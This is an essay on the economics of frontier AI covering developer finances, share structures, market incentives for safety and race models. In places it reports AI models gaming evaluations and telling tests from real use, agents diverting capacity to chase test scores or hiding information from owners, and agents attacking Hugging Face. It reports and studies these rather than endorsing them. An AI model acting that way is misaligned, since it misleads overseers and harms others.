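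Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave such mergers out of their analysis because they find the effects hard to predict. This is a sizeable gap, since many of Anthropic's suppliers are also its owners or rivals. Their case against monopoly is persuasive for ordinary tasks, where a model from last spring is good enough, but weaker for the hardest and longest tasks, which matter most for replacing whole jobs.

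### What the accounts and share prices show

The two leading independent developers sell a lot and earn little. Their third-quarter figures look like this:

| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about 15% | −109% |

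Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* explains that the revenue figures are not strictly comparable because the companies have counted sales differently. Adjusted margins leave out some costs. Anthropic's operating loss, for example, includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* notes that accounting changes in the value of notes and derivatives caused most of this year's net losses.

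Competition has already moved some of the gain to customers. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win business from Anthropic. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other models in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But buyers do not treat all models as interchangeable. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, although cheaper models were available.

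Goldstein and Salib attribute the heavy losses to spending on research and growth, and a company that expects a large prize might sensibly lose money for years to win it. So far, though, neither company's accounts contain anything like the rent that a monopolist would earn from replacing wages.

Investors are betting that this will change. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, plus $26 billion in a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia. The shares closed their first day at $97.17. That price valued the company at $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion counting shares that employees and others can still acquire, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI's last funding round valued it at about $1.25 trillion. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion on the day of Anthropic's debut,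 according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

Anthropic's price can be compared with what the company would be worth if competition kept profits low. Goldstein and Salib sketch such a future for 2045, in which the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year and four developers have automated about 6% of it. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1%, as a supermarket does, and so earns $100 billion. If investors then paid 25 times annual profit, each developer would be worth $2.5 trillion in 2045. Someone who wants an 8% annual return would pay about $580 billion for that today. Even if Anthropic's profit also rose steadily from about $10 billion a year now to $100 billion in 2045, and shareholders received all of it, the total would be only about $1 trillion.

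Shareholders who bought Anthropic at $1.75 trillion expected more than thin margins in a competitive market. They might be wrong, and the Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some already doubt whether the company can withstand cheaper open-source rivals. But their expectations influence the company's behaviour either way, because its managers now have to answer to people who paid for a large and lasting profit.

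### Capital can gain even if developers do not

If competition keeps developers' profits low, the rest of their revenue does not necessarily go to workers. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, the four developers together collect $40 trillion a year and keep $0.4 trillion. The other $39.6 trillion pays for energy and computing. Today some of that money would become wages for electricians, miners and factory workers. If AI and robots do those jobs as well, nearly all of it goes to the owners of chips, power stations and land. These owners would not need a monopoly to receive enormous incomes, because they would earn a normal return on an enormous amount of capital.

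Goldstein and Salib think inequality might nevertheless fall in this scenario, because developers' investors do badly while the world gets seven times richer. They concede that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could take the surplus, and that existing monopolies in other industries could profit from automation.

Some workers also gain, at least for a time. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those who build AI, those whom AI can replace, and those, such as nurses, who neither build AI nor can be replaced by it. In the paper's model, builders' wages grow faster than the economy because AI companies and other employers compete for the same engineers. Nurses' wages grow at the same rate as the economy. Replaceable workers' wages fall in absolute terms because employers will not pay them more than the AI costs.

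The model also implies that competition is an imperfect remedy, because it hurts replaceable workers more than monopoly does. A monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it, so fewer workers lose their jobs and their wages fall less. Competition lowers the price of AI and increases total output, which leaves more money to compensate these workers, but somebody has to decide to compensate them. These results depend on people continuing to build AI. If AI learns to build itself, the engineers become replaceable too.

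### Saving for a share of AI labour

If capital collects what workers lose, it matters a great deal who owns capital when AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks what people would do now if they expected this. In his model, AI takes over all human labour on some unknown date. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now does the work, and households receive its wages according to their wealth on that date. Household *i*, with capital k, receives

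l_i = (k_i/K)^λ ÷ (the average of (k/K)^λ over all households)

where K is average wealth. The parameter λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone receives an equal share, as if the government had given each household an AI worker. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another receives 10% more AI labour. If λ is 4, it receives 46% more.

This gives every household an extra reason to save. A household that has more wealth than others when AI arrives will permanently collect part of what would have been the others' wages. But other households reason the same way, so everyone saves more and nobody gains an advantage. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma because all households would be better off if they agreed to save less, but each would have an incentive to break the agreement.

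Interest rates rise because only capital, such as a stake in a factory, counts towards the later share. Money lent through a bond does not. A bond therefore has to pay enough extra to make up for the missing claim on AI labour. Leaving aside an adjustment for risk, the bond rate is roughly

r_b = r_k + pλW/k

where r_k is the return on capital, p is the probability that AI arrives next year, k is the household's capital and W is the present value of its future AI wages. Suppose capital returns 3%, the probability is 5%, λ is 1, and the future AI wages are worth 1.4 times the household's capital. The extra term is then 7%, and the bond has to pay about 10%.

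Maresca runs the full model with two sets of forecasts for when AI will arrive. One comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other from Metaculus, a forecasting website that puts more weight on the next few years. The model produces these interest rates in its first year:

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
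| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from moving λ from 0 to 1. Meanwhile, the return on capital falls because people have saved so much that there are more machines than good uses for them. The return on capital and the interest rate usually move together.

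In the model, households also save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca himself calls extreme. Real households save far less, and American government debt pays far below 10%. Most savers probably do not expect AI to take over all work soon, and many could not save much more if they did. Someone with a large portfolio can enter this competition, but a family that spends its whole income on rent and food cannot.

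Maresca's result depends most on the assumption that the supply of AI labour is fixed. If people can build more of it, as they can in the models in the previous section, latecomers can buy AI workers later, and being rich when AI labour arrives matters less. Maresca also assumes the link between wealth and later shares of AI labour without explaining it. That link is most plausible where early owners can keep others out, for instance by holding shares in the one developer whose lead lasts. Orders for Anthropic's shares came to about six times the number on offer. Some of those investors may have wanted a claim on AI labour, though others surely hoped only for a quick profit.

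### OpenAI: a cap on profits and a fight over control

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on part of the profits and a say in decisions, usually through a vote on who sits on the board. AI developers have repeatedly separated these two rights.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company underneath the nonprofit that could take investment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a stake of $10 million. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company, so investors had no formal control. A cap that high matters only if the company earns an extraordinary amount of money, and OpenAI's founders thought AGI might make that possible.

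In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the employees had leverage because OpenAI was worth little without them. They also had a financial interest in the outcome, since a sale of employees' shares was pending.

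Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and its contract gave it the right to use OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived, which OpenAI's board would determine. This limit was meant to keep a single commercial partner from controlling AGI, but it also let the board cut off OpenAI's most important investor by declaring that AGI existed. In late 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. Microsoft was mainly defending its access to the technology, which neither a dividend nor a board seat would have replaced.

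OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter* describes the business as still nominally under the nonprofit's control but able to raise money much like any other company. The reorganisation removed the profit cap and gave Microsoft about 27% of the shares and the nonprofit about 26%. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration that AGI had arrived.

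The nonprofit had exchanged its right to everything above a cap on investors' returns for a fixed share of the total. Suppose investors' capped claims came to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement and would receive $130 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion before and would receive $1.3 trillion now. The nonprofit gets more under the new arrangement if OpenAI is a moderate success, and much less if AGI replaces wages on a large scale. The founders designed the cap for that second case, in which private investors gain most from the change.

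Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival developer xAI, fought the change. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its promise to develop AGI for the public's benefit. In February 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. The board refused within days. The offer made it harder for OpenAI to value the nonprofit's stake at a low price, but it covered cash rights as well as control, so it does not show the price of control alone. Musk also stood to gain from delaying a competitor.

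OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors got most of the financial rights they wanted, but the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board.

### Founders who keep the votes

Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 13% of Meta's shares but about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. He has tried to preserve that control. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, proposed issuing shares without votes, which would have let him give away most of his fortune and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan shortly before the trial.

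Other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, so they can object to his decisions only by selling their shares. In October 2025 he announced that Meta would spend up to $72 billion on AI that year, and its shares fell by 11%, wiping out over $200 billion in value. His own holding lost around $26 billion, but he could afford the loss and kept control of the decision.

Anthropic separates money from control more thoroughly. Its shares come in five classes, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out:

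| Class | Holder | Cash rights | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, others | Yes | One vote per share |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | Almost none |

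The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains that the seven founders decide by majority how to use their single Class F share. Any four of them therefore control 50.1% of the general vote. Their power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each holds about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering, a stake worth over $20 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their stake to charity, but they have arranged to keep their votes.

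Anthropic says the founders should have votes without the money because they are well placed to protect its mission of developing AI responsibly, even when doing so reduces profits. In its filing, the company warned investors that it might make decisions against their financial interests. In an open letter published that week, opponents of the share offering called it a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good." The founders' decision to give up money is good evidence that they are not motivated by it, but little evidence of how they will use the power they keep.

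The public bought the shares anyway, at $83 each. Investors will evidently pay a great deal for cash rights alone when they expect large profits. Nobody knows how much more they would have paid for a vote that could affect the outcome, because no such Anthropic share exists.

The trust is supposed to check everyone else's power, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but they can replace a majority of the directors, who could then dismiss him. The trust's power also exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors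 will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a hostile takeover slower and harder.

Anthropic's trustees have much the same formal authority that OpenAI's board had in 2023. They would meet similar resistance if they tried to stop the release of a very profitable model. The share offering made thousands of Anthropic's employees millionaires, and much of that wealth depends on a share price that could fall overnight if the trustees blocked the release.

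## Why owners pay for controllable AI, and where that demand stops

If an AI agent that replaces a clerk pays the wrong invoices or invents a delivery date, somebody has to find and correct the mistake, and the employer may be better off keeping the clerk. Owners and customers therefore have a selfish reason to pay for AI that follows instructions. This is the best argument that the profit motive makes AI safer, and it is a strong one for some kinds of harm.

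### What reliability is worth

In the earlier example, the AI does the work of a $60,000 employee, and checking its work costs $8,000 a year. Suppose the AI might also make one serious mistake in a year, such as sending a large payment to a fraudster, which would cost the employer $100,000. If the chance of this is 50%, the expected loss is $50,000, and the employer would pay at most $2,000 a year for the AI. If the developer reduces the chance to 10%, the employer would pay up to $42,000. Across a million such jobs, the improvement is worth $40 billion a year, and a developer that achieves it before its rivals can charge for much of that value.

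Reliability matters even more for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, completes a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A developer that wants to sell AI for week-long jobs therefore has to cut errors much further than one that sells a chatbot.

Some safety research has paid for itself this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which turned models that only continued text into assistants people would pay for.

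Accidents cost money too, and the company that deploys the AI often pays first. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about refunds. Developers also face claims. CNAS describes court cases over chatbots whose users later killed themselves or other people.

It is less clear that accidents reduce developers' sales. Pinter mentions that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's revenue still grew by nearly 50% that quarter. It might have grown faster without the incident, but there is no sign that customers left in large numbers.

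### Which customers ask for safety

How much safety developers can sell depends on who is buying. CNAS distinguishes four markets, including the developers' own use of their models:

| Customer | Reasons to want safe AI | Where the demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Legal duties, reputation, IT departments that watch for odd behaviour | They struggle to compare the risks of different models |
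| Governments | Little tolerance for unpredictable systems, and a stake in avoiding national disasters | They may want developers to remove limits on military use or surveillance |
| Consumers | Concern for their own data and safety | They give little thought to harm that lands on others |
| Developers themselves | They rely on the results, and few people have access | Outsiders see little, and safeguards may seem unnecessary for a model that nobody will release |

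People in the industry expect businesses to become the largest market. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from them, and OpenAI has projected that they will supply about 40% of its revenue by 2030. CNAS thinks demand from businesses could start a race to the top, in which developers compete to show that their models are reliable. But the caution that makes businesses want safe AI can also keep them from buying any. In the Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cites, only 18% of American businesses used AI.

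A business that wants safe AI also has trouble recognising it. With each release, developers publish a model card that describes the model's tests and known risks, but every company uses its own format and writes mainly for engineers. Outside evaluators such as METR write mainly for researchers. A buyer who cannot tell which of two models is safer will not pay more for the safer one, so its developer may never recover the money it spent on safety.

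Better documents would solve only part of this problem. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A customer who relies on test results may therefore pay for a model that scores well in tests but does not behave well in use.

Consumer demand can even make models less safe. Consumer products make money when many users keep coming back, and people like a chatbot that is kind to them. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. A user who enjoys the conversation may never discover these errors, and the models' scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

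Developers' own use of AI matters, even though it doesn't appear in sales figures. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and developers usually have stronger models in-house than they sell. Developers want research assistants that work, and criminals have fewer chances to misuse a model that is kept in-house. But if an internal model misbehaves, there is no customer who can switch to another developer, and outsiders may never find out.

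### When somebody else bears the loss

Suppose a developer can take a measure that reduces the chance of a serious failure this year from 2% to 1%. The failure would cost the developer $1 billion in lost sales, repairs and compensation, and everyone else $50 billion. The measure is then worth $10 million to the developer (1% of $1 billion) and $510 million to society as a whole (1% of $51 billion).

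If the measure costs $5 million, the developer buys it and everybody gains. If it costs $100 million, a developer that cares only about profit does not buy it, although society would gain $410 million on net. The developer declines because it receives only about 2% of the benefit, not because it is reckless or has misjudged the odds.

Untraced failures widen the gap. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. If only 40% of failures are traced to the developer, the measure is worth $4 million to the developer but still $510 million to society. The developer then also has a reason not to monitor failures closely. With a 2% chance of failure, better monitoring that raised the proportion traced to the developer from 40% to 80% would raise its expected loss from $8 million to $16 million. Monitoring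 would still be worthwhile for the developer if fixing problems early saves it more than that extra $8 million.

A court could hold the developer liable for all the damage, but it could collect only what the developer owns. If the developer is worth $5 billion, the measure is worth at most $50 million to it, even if the law holds it liable for the full $51 billion. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt the company, a disaster ten times worse costs its shareholders nothing extra. A few rich developers may therefore be safer in this respect than many poor ones, since shareholders who paid $1.75 trillion for Anthropic have far more to lose than a start-up's shareholders. But even $1.75 trillion would not cover the damage from a global catastrophe, and no payment could compensate the people who died in it.

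In other cases the harm is deliberate, and demand for controllable AI increases it. A lender might, for example, use AI agents to talk people into loans they cannot repay. If the agents followed every instruction, the scheme might earn the lender $20 million and cost borrowers $100 million. If they blundered or refused half the time, it would earn the lender $10 million and cost borrowers $50 million. The lender would therefore pay up to $10 million for agents that always obeyed, and borrowers would lose another $50 million.

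### Safety in a supply chain

Most companies buy access to a developer's model and adapt it rather than train their own, so it is unclear whether the developer or the buyer will pay to make it safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves them money, but it occasionally gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

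With one developer and several agencies, Tsoy's model has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency negotiates its fee with the developer separately.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training, which benefits only itself.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per unit sold is

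c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b measures the accident costs that training can reduce. The agency's own safety data is k, and n is the developer's, counting the safety the model starts with. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data fits the agency's work less well, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows.

Each agency adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. A safer chatbot lowers the agency's costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, although they are a loss to its rivals. Together the agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. With m agencies, a small cut in one agency's costs is worth

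(2 + γ(m−2))/(2 − γ)

times as much to that agency as to the whole industry, where γ runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. For five agencies and γ = 0.8, this comes to about 3.7. If β = 1, they end up with about 1.9 times as much effective safety data as would be best for their joint profit.

More rivals can also reduce safety. When five agencies share the market instead of two, each sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. With γ and β unchanged, each agency's target level of safety data falls by about 20%.

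The developer, by contrast, pays nothing in the main version of the model when a chatbot misleads a traveller, and it profits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer AI model. If it has half the bargaining power, it gets half of the extra value. If the agencies pay by subscription, do some safety training of their own, and ρ is 0.5, the developer collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by paying together for more safety data, but each negotiates alone.

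As long as the agencies still do some training, they make up the shortfall, and the final chatbots are just as safe. But the industry wastes money, because five agencies repeat work the developer could have done once. With enough customers, the developer may do so much training that the agencies stop doing any. An agency that uses an open-weight model gets no further help from a developer and has to pay for all the extra safety training itself.

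Tsoy supports the commercial case for safety, but only for accidents that are small and frequent, that more data reliably reduces, and that the company using the AI pays for. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI lowers costs only slightly, so that no company can use it to drive the others out of business. That cost assumption may be reasonable for a travel chatbot, but not for AI that does a $60,000 job for $12,000.

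The main comparison also leaves out harm to customers that the agencies do not pay for. When Tsoy includes this harm, the best level of safety spending can go up or down. Safer chatbots directly reduce it, but they also make the service cheaper, so people buy more and suffer more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

### Agents that work for the score

Tsoy's chatbots make mistakes, whereas the agents in Pinter's model divert computing capacity from useful work to chasing test scores. Each agent chooses the diverted amount b to maximise

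m × profit(A − b) + score(b)

where A is its total capacity and m is the share of profits that firms expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits the whole economy. The owner knows how the agent chooses but cannot dictate how it uses the capacity.

Market prices indirectly restrain the diversion. If agents everywhere divert more, software firms have less useful AI and want fewer engineers to work alongside it, so engineers' wages fall. Lower wages and the scarcity of useful AI make each remaining unit of it more profitable. Because the agent's objective includes profit, the agent then diverts less than it would if wages had stayed the same. Pinter calls this price discipline. Output and profits still fall, though by less, and the engineers bear part of the cost.

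Shared risk weakens this restraint. Total diversion X makes the economy-wide disaster more likely, with probability

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The disaster destroys profits, but the agent keeps its test score. An agent that expects a disaster therefore gains less from useful work and diverts more, which makes the disaster likelier still.

Two stable outcomes are possible. In Pinter's illustration, the disaster would destroy 99% of output, and expected diversion matches actual diversion at about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. The middle level is unstable because a small change in expectations moves diversion further away from it. At 3%, the chance of disaster is about 14%, firms expect to keep 86% of their profits, and useful work is attractive. At 87%, disaster is almost certain, firms expect to keep about 2%, and the agents have little reason not to chase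 test scores. The technology and the agents' objectives are the same in both cases; only the agents' expectations differ, and they prove correct each time.

These numbers are not a forecast, since even the better outcome has a one-in-seven chance of ruin. To get more plausible ones, Pinter asked four AI models for three sets of estimates each. All twelve central estimates gave a single outcome, with diversion between 1% and 6.6% and a chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3% in a year. This is weak evidence, because the low diversion mostly reflects the AI models' guesses about how much agents would divert, and in two of their more pessimistic scenarios the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%.

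Owners in the model can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for software that does not work. Pinter finds that they do not always buy too little of it, even though part of the benefit goes to others. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI less profitable and partly cancels the improvement. Firms more clearly go wrong in how they divide their money between AI capacity and verification. Moving a little spending from capacity to verification, compared with what firms would choose for themselves, makes people better off because it reduces the risk of disaster without sacrificing useful output.

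In one example where firms install too much AI, people would be best off with 14% less capacity than firms choose. With two industries, the result can reverse. If makers of electronic devices expand their AI, software becomes scarcer and more valuable, and the agents in software firms may divert less.

Price discipline requires the agent's objective to include the firm's profit. An agent trained only to pass tests would not respond to wages. Pinter also leaves out two possibilities. A firm could switch to another developer's more reliable agent, which would strengthen the market's restraint, and the agent could hide information from its owner, which might weaken that restraint.

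Neither model includes an owner who wants to harm someone, as the lender does. In Tsoy's model, companies want fewer accidents, and in Pinter's, owners want their agents to do honest work.

### Obedience serves whoever gives the orders

The lender wants operator alignment, but its borrowers need social alignment. A developer can make money by selling the lender operator alignment, and may lose the sale if it insists on social alignment too. The borrowers could in theory outbid the lender, since they have $50 million at stake and the lender has only $10 million. But if there are 100,000 of them, each stands to lose about $500, and they don't know they will be affected until the agents call.

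Competition between developers would help the lender too. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show that a user can do almost as well with several badly aligned models as with one that is perfectly aligned. Their example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems from different drug companies. Each system aims for good treatment but is biased towards its own company's drugs. If the biases point in different directions, some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to the doctor's own. When the doctor tests all the systems and picks the most useful, each company has a reason to make its system more useful to her than its rivals' systems.

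Collina and colleagues also tested how often such an average exists. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then reworded its instructions to create up to 100 imperfect copies. A weighted average of the copies matched the original much better than the best single copy did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls.

The result depends on the models having different faults. If every model flatters the doctor because flattery earned high ratings in training, no weighted average of them will be free of flattery. More importantly, the result protects only the user's interests. A lender who tests several developers' agents and keeps the one that sells the most bad loans is choosing in the same way as the doctor, so better competition would give the lender a better tool for selling bad loans.

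### Limits on what customers may order

Developers can reply that they do not sell unconditional obedience. According to Bengio and colleagues, they commonly publish policies that forbid certain uses, and they often close the accounts of customers they catch committing crimes. Some also vet customers before giving them access to sensitive capabilities. Several publish a specification of how their models should behave, which can include orders the model should refuse. A well-trained model might therefore decline to pressure a borrower, even if the lender tells it to.

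Developers have commercial reasons to set these limits. A company that sells $17 billion of AI in a quarter, as Anthropic did, has little reason to risk a scandal for a lender's $10 million. Respectable businesses may also prefer a supplier whose models do not help fraudsters. So the market does provide some social alignment, as a by-product of developers protecting their reputations.

But the developers set the limits themselves. CNAS describes safeguards against misuse as discretionary, and Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have no established way to validate a developer's decision about how much risk to accept before releasing a model. Laws still apply, but much harmful conduct is legal or hard to prosecute.

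The limits are also easiest to enforce against customers with little power. A developer loses little by closing a small lender's account, but a government is a far more valuable customer and can also make laws and launch investigations. CNAS reported that Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute in March 2026 over who decides how the military uses AI. The dispute concerned the kind of safeguards a government might want a developer to relax. If the developer refuses, a private company has restricted what an elected government may do, but if it agrees, the limits no longer apply to the customer that can do the most damage with an obedient AI.

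Customers who dislike a developer's limits can go elsewhere. The lender could download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, if it has the technical skill and does not need the most capable AI. Limits would be harder to escape if only one or two developers sold AI good enough for the job, but those developers would then decide for everybody what AI may be used for. Their policies would still not constrain the developers themselves, because a developer can rewrite its own policy and run its best models in-house with fewer restrictions than it imposes on anyone else.

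## How competition between developers trades safety for speed

Customers, courts and the cost of accidents give a developer reasons to be careful, but its rivals give it a reason to hurry. Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning a prize worth $1 trillion, the extra profit from being first to sell AI that can replace most workers. Each still has a month of safety testing to do. If both do it, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both companies. Each developer that skips its tests adds 5 percentage points to that chance. A developer that skips them while its rival does not has a 60% chance of winning. One developer's expected winnings then look like this:

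| | The rival tests | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | $475 billion | $360 billion |
| It skips | $540 billion | $425 billion |

Each company expects to earn more by skipping safety testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and expect $425 billion each, $50 billion less than if both had tested. Skipping also raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 15%, a risk shared by people who own no part of either company and can't win the prize.

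Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this argument into a formal model in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The race ends when one team succeeds, and that team's level of safety determines whether disaster follows. Adding teams can increase the danger. So can giving teams more information about their own and their rivals' abilities, because they may then take bigger risks. Some later models use different assumptions and reach the opposite results.

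### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each developer divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

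The model also has a critical market size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a developer. Developers race even when the market is larger than this.

An invented example shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Winning is worth $100 billion to a developer, and a catastrophe would cost its owners $400 billion. Four rivals are already racing to build AGI, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a fifth developer stays out, it expects to lose $80 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22% and the expected loss from catastrophe to $88 billion. But it also gets a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, which is worth $15.6 billion on average. Its expected loss is therefore $72.4 billion, less than if it stayed out. Even a developer certain to win this five-way race, however, would expect to be $10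 billion worse off than if nobody built AGI.

Dziuda gave the same explanation to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a catastrophe hits a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every company relieves each of the pressure to cut corners.

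In this model, extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. More money for each developer can also make AGI safer when the number of developers is below the critical size, because some of the money goes into safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case in which a catastrophe would harm a developer equally whoever caused it, and somebody will run the risk in any case. The harm is then the same whether the developer moves first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice, and making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't slow anybody down. This argument depends on rivals going ahead regardless. If one developer's restraint can change what another does, the harm from a catastrophe affects the choice again.

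### Whether more rivals make it worse

By contrast, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, presents a model in which a race between exactly two competitors can be the most reckless kind.

In this model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrain its AI. Looser restraints make the AI more competitive, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restraints any developer chooses. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers end up with the same level of restraint, and the preferences of the most reckless one determine what that level can be.

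With N developers, the gain from being slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to

(N − 1)/N²

The gain is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field. The gain also depends on how decisive a technical lead is. If even a slight lead almost guarantees victory, all the developers drop their restraints, even if each cares far more about surviving than about winning.

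Polborn notes that the two-developer result applies when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Under the paper's formula, a developer that valued winning three times as much as avoiding catastrophe would be more reckless against two rivals than against one. The 2025 and 2026 models also add up risk differently. A fifth company brings no danger of its own if only the most reckless developer matters, but it pushes every company to shift spending from safety to speed if each has to split a limited budget between them. Actual AI risk probably has some of both features, because one badly contained model could be enough for a disaster and five companies have five chances to build it.

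### When two developers can hold back

Developers can also watch and respond to each other for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. In the model, a disaster is possible only while the most capable AI exceeds what safety research can handle. It can then happen at any time, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

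At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Two cutoffs then determine what happens:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each company gives up when both slow down to the speed of safety research. If the disaster rate is below this cutoff, both companies do better by racing than by slowing down together, so restraint cannot last. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a company gives up when it slows down alone. If the disaster rate is above this cutoff, a company does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

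Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30%, safety research moves at half speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

| Disaster rate | What two equally advanced companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Race |
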